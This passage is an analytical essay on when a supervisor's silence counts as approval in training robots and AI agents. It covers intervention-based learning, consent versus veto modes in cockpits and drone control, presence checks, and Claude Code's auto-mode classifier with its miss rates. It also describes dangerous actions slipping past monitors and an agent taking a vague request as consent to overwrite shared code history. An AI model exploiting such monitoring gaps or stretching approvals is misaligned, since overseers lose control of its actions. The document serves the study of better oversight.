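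### Relying on an earlier policy

Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT) takes its extra information from an earlier policy. When the simulated supervisor missed 80% of the steps that called for an intervention, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF 31%. RIFT still did well when the supervisor missed 99% of those steps.

False alarms hurt RIFT more than misses did. When false alarms interrupted about 90% of otherwise successful attempts, RIFT's success rate was 91%. When they interrupted 99%, its success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's 59%. Pronovost and colleagues explain that a false alarm ends the attempt, so the robot learns nothing about what would have come next.

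The results for missed interventions are impressive, but the 99% miss rate was less severe than it sounds because the simulated supervisor had a separate chance to react at every step. If unacceptable behaviour lasts 50 steps, a supervisor who misses 99% of steps still interrupts it about 40% of the time, whereas a real supervisor who is on the phone would miss all 50 steps. The misses were also equally likely everywhere, as Elkan and Noto assume.

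A weak penalty can be enough if ω, the weight on the prior policy, is also small. In the earlier garden example, the prior policy crossed 60% of the time. The table shows how often RIFT's ideal policy would cross when the supervisor misses some crossings at random.

| Crossings missed | Crosses with ω = 0.1 | Crosses with ω = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | almost never | almost never |
| 90% | 36% | almost never |
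| 99% | 58% | almost never |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

With the smaller weight, even one correction per hundred crossings changes the robot's behaviour, provided it collects enough data to measure such a small penalty. But if the supervisor never watches the garden, RIFT leaves the old habit unchanged, and the robot keeps crossing 60% of the time whatever the value of ω. If the earlier policy had been learned from people who stay off lawns, the robot would stay off them even on unwatched streets. It would be following those people's example, because the interventions would still carry no information about those streets.

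## How can supervision be arranged so that silence carries information?

Statistical corrections deal with weak silences after the fact. The depot could also change how its supervisor works, so that more silences follow an actual judgement. For example, it could switch from veto mode to consent mode, so that the robot stops at the edge of each garden and waits for the supervisor to tap "approve". Experiments with pilots and drone operators suggest that this helps in some conditions, but that people also approve things they haven't noticed.

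### Pilots in consent mode

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, called clearances. The aircraft's automation proposed how to carry out each clearance and needed the pilot's consent. Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught.

The conflicts were of two kinds, which *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) had defined. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or acts in a way the pilot doesn't want. Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts,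 above all when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains that pilots in automated cockpits mostly check for what they expect to see. When a pilot selects a different runway, for example, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the approach. The pilot confirms the new runway and often misses the deletion. A depot supervisor who approves "deliver to number 12" could similarly confirm the address and miss that the route crosses number 10's lawn.

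Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots' high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts, but so did their low trust in the automation. Complacency therefore can't be the whole explanation. Olson also blames displays that gave pilots too little information about the automation's goals.

Doing part of the work may help people notice errors. Olson describes a 1999 simulator experiment in which some pilots had a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. These pilots were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude, and when the aircraft climbed, some looked for a fault in the autopilot. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task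 when they made the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did everything. Full automation gives the pilot even less to do than veto mode, so this result is better evidence for keeping people involved than for consent mode in particular.

### Supervising several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, consent mode and veto mode for people supervising up to four simulated drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews this experiment and a 2004 follow-up. Consent mode appeared to give the best performance, the best situational awareness and the most trust.

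Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, got a different result. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones through two half-hour missions, one with few changes of plan and one with many. Three people used each of four levels of automation, the highest of which was veto mode. Veto mode had the best scores, but in the mission with many changes it was significantly better than only one other level. At that level, the closest to consent mode, the software predicted busy periods and recommended ways to relieve them.

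Mitchell and colleagues attribute the poor scores to a display that highlighted future busy periods. People responded by trying to rearrange the whole schedule, and kept asking for later deadlines while other drones waited. The display might have caused the same trouble in veto mode, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consent.

The detailed results don't support the summary's further claim that veto mode led to more strikes on friendly targets. The whole experiment had only eight wrong strikes, with no significant difference between the levels, and relatively many of them also occurred at the manual level.

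Consent mode tends to fail when people have too much to approve. Cummings and colleagues warn that it can overload someone who supervises many vehicles, and cite experiments in which performance fell sharply as the workload rose. They also describe a 2006 project by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators accepted or rejected plans proposed by four, six or eight armed drones. The operators got into the habit of "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and the drones destroyed more things that were not targets.

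*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who seemed to prefer consent mode, and most of those who did gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards veto mode when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Veto mode makes sense for less critical tasks because a missed error does less damage. But time pressure lowers the correction probability d and a high workload lowers the watching probability w, so in those two cases pilots would be choosing veto mode when their silence was least informative.

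### Pausing when nobody is watching

A presence check warns the person or stops the system when the person seems to have stopped paying attention. Some cars use a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, had a "watch mode" that paused it on sensitive sites such as email if the user became inactive or left the page.

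Pausing when nobody is watching raises w by removing the actions that would have gone unseen. If the depot supervisor watches 30% of the time, letting the robot move only while they are watching would raise the likelihood ratio of a silence from about 1.4 to 9.8. If the check on their attention were less reliable, so that they were attentive for only 80% of the time the robot was moving, the ratio would be 3.5.

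The robot would also lose up to 70% of its working time, which is a lot to give up for better training data. It would need somewhere safe to pause, since it would be dangerous to stop halfway across a road because the supervisor has glanced at the phone. And a camera can't tell whether the supervisor has understood the picture, so pausing does little to improve d.

### Fewer and larger decisions

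Anthropic reports that people rejected 39% of plans but 3% of permission requests. This difference fits the idea that people think harder about one large decision than about each in a long series of small ones.

However, plans may deserve rejection more often. If 50% of plans and 4% of requests were objectionable, and users never rejected a good one, then users would be catching 78% of the bad plans and 75% of the bad requests, and nearly all of the contrast would come from the quality of the proposals. Planting similar errors in plans and in permission requests would show whether a proposal's size affects how often users catch them, but Anthropic's published test covered only the requests.

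Software can also reduce the number of decisions a supervisor has to make by approving the routine ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's riskier actions in two stages. The fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases.

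In auto mode, a flagged action normally goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer approach. The table shows what would happen if flagged actions went to a person instead, assuming 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous.

| What the person reviews | Decisions | Share that are dangerous | Dangerous actions never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Actions flagged by the first stage | about 93 | 10% | 0.7 |
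| Actions flagged by both stages | about 12 | 68% | 1.7 |

With 12 decisions, most of them about real dangers, the person has time to think and no longer has the rare-target problem. But one or two dangerous actions never reach a person. The system also learns nothing about what the person wants from the other 988 actions, because only software has passed them.

With larger decisions, people and software can also stretch one approval to cover too much. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might take a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, a supervisor's approval of a delivery plan is good evidence that they accept the route on the screen, but not that they accept a shortcut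 the robot chooses later.

### Time to object

A waiting period raises d by giving a watching supervisor time to act. In the earlier example with a median reaction time of three seconds, the supervisor could stop only 1% of unacceptable one-second garden crossings, and silence had a likelihood ratio of 1.01. If the robot announced each crossing and waited five seconds, the supervisor could stop about 83%, and the ratio would rise to 5.6.

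Waiting adds almost no information when the supervisor is absent. If the probability that the supervisor is watching is 0.3, the ratio would be only 1.3. Waiting five seconds before each of 400 turns a day would take 33 minutes, but waiting only at the edges of 20 gardens would take less than two. It therefore makes sense to reserve the delay for actions that are hard to undo, and to require explicit consent for the most serious ones.

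The period for objecting also has to be long enough for the supervisor to check the decision, which takes longer than pressing a button. Cummings and colleagues report that Patriot operators had about 15 seconds to veto the system's decision. That is plenty of time to react, but the displays were confusing and often wrong, so the operators had little to base an objection on.

### Letting the robot ask

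The robot can ask for help when it is unsure, instead of relying on the supervisor to notice trouble. Olson describes two air accidents that show what can happen when automation doesn't do this. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 bound for Cali, Colombia, meant to select a navigation point called Rozo but entered "R", the code for a beacon near Bogotá. The flight computer turned the aircraft nearly 180 degrees without questioning the instruction. The crew took almost a minute to notice, and the aircraft hit a mountain. In the other accident, an engine failed on a China Airlines 747, and the autopilot made larger and larger corrections to keep the wings level. The crew could not easily see how much it was correcting, and when they switched it off, the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they regained control.

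ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues introduced in 2021, has the robot ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. The robot treats a situation as unfamiliar when several copies of its policy, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about what to do, and as risky when a learned estimate of its chance of completing the task is low. The developer decides how often the robot may ask for help, and the software sets the thresholds to match.

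Asking about an action raises w, the probability that the supervisor is watching, to nearly 1 for that action, but it can lower w for the others. Suppose 100 of the robot's 1,000 actions are unacceptable. A supervisor who watches 30% of the time corrects 27 of them. If the robot instead asks about 100 actions, including 60 of the unacceptable ones, the supervisor might catch 54. But if the supervisor stops watching between questions, they catch none of the other 40, and their silence about the 900 actions the robot didn't ask about has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

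Those 40 are the errors the robot makes with confidence. If it has crossed the same garden a hundred times and its software counted every silence as approval, it will rate the crossing as familiar and safe, so it will never ask about it. Questions from the learner work best when the supervisor also randomly checks some of the actions the learner is sure about.

### Recording "not reviewed"

The easiest measure is to have the log record whether the supervisor corrected an action, reviewed it and let it pass, or did not review it, instead of leaving the same blank field in the last two cases. This changes neither w nor d, but it separates the silences that carry information from those that don't, which removed most of the false approvals in the estate example.

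An action should be labelled "not reviewed" unless there is positive evidence that somebody looked at it. If a waiting period runs out, the robot may go ahead, but the action stays "not reviewed" unless the supervisor had the feed open. A coding agent would need similar labels. Claude Code allows file edits inside a project without running its classifier on them, and it lets users permit whole types of command in advance. A developer who later trains on these actions should not count them as approved by the user.

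The label leaves developers with less training data. It can also become unreliable if managers reward supervisors for a high share of reviewed actions, because supervisors may open camera feeds without watching them.

### When nobody answers

An agent that asks a question also needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes, or it could wait for hours. Anthropic has published a rule for one such case. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running without an interface, nobody can answer, so the software ends the process rather than treating the user's absence as permission. This rule applies only after repeated blocks, and Anthropic's description includes no time limit for a user who is present but doesn't reply.

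For the delivery robot, an equivalent rule would be to keep to the pavement or park somewhere safe. This delays a parcel, but it doesn't create a silence that training software could wrongly count as approval.

### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

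The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a supervisor can know about the bias and still look away from a robot that has behaved well for months. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so complying with it wouldn't show that a supervisor's silence is informative.

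### The cost of another check

Every check uses some of the attention it is supposed to protect. A supervisor with an hour for reviews can spend a minute on each of 60 decisions or six seconds on each of 600. If the depot adds a prompt for every garden, a box to confirm that the supervisor is present, and a reminder about automation bias, the supervisor may learn to click through all three.

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users don't appear as careless reviewers in the approval figures, because they no longer see those prompts.

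Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is a strong argument for letting software do the routine checking. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, whereas the human testers stopped 13.6%. The testers also added little as a second line of defence. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught.

But the classifier enforces rules about danger, and it can't supply a preference the user never expressed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The depot could likewise let software keep the robot out of traffic and reserve the supervisor's attention for questions only the supervisor can answer, such as whether saving twenty seconds is worth crossing somebody's lawn.
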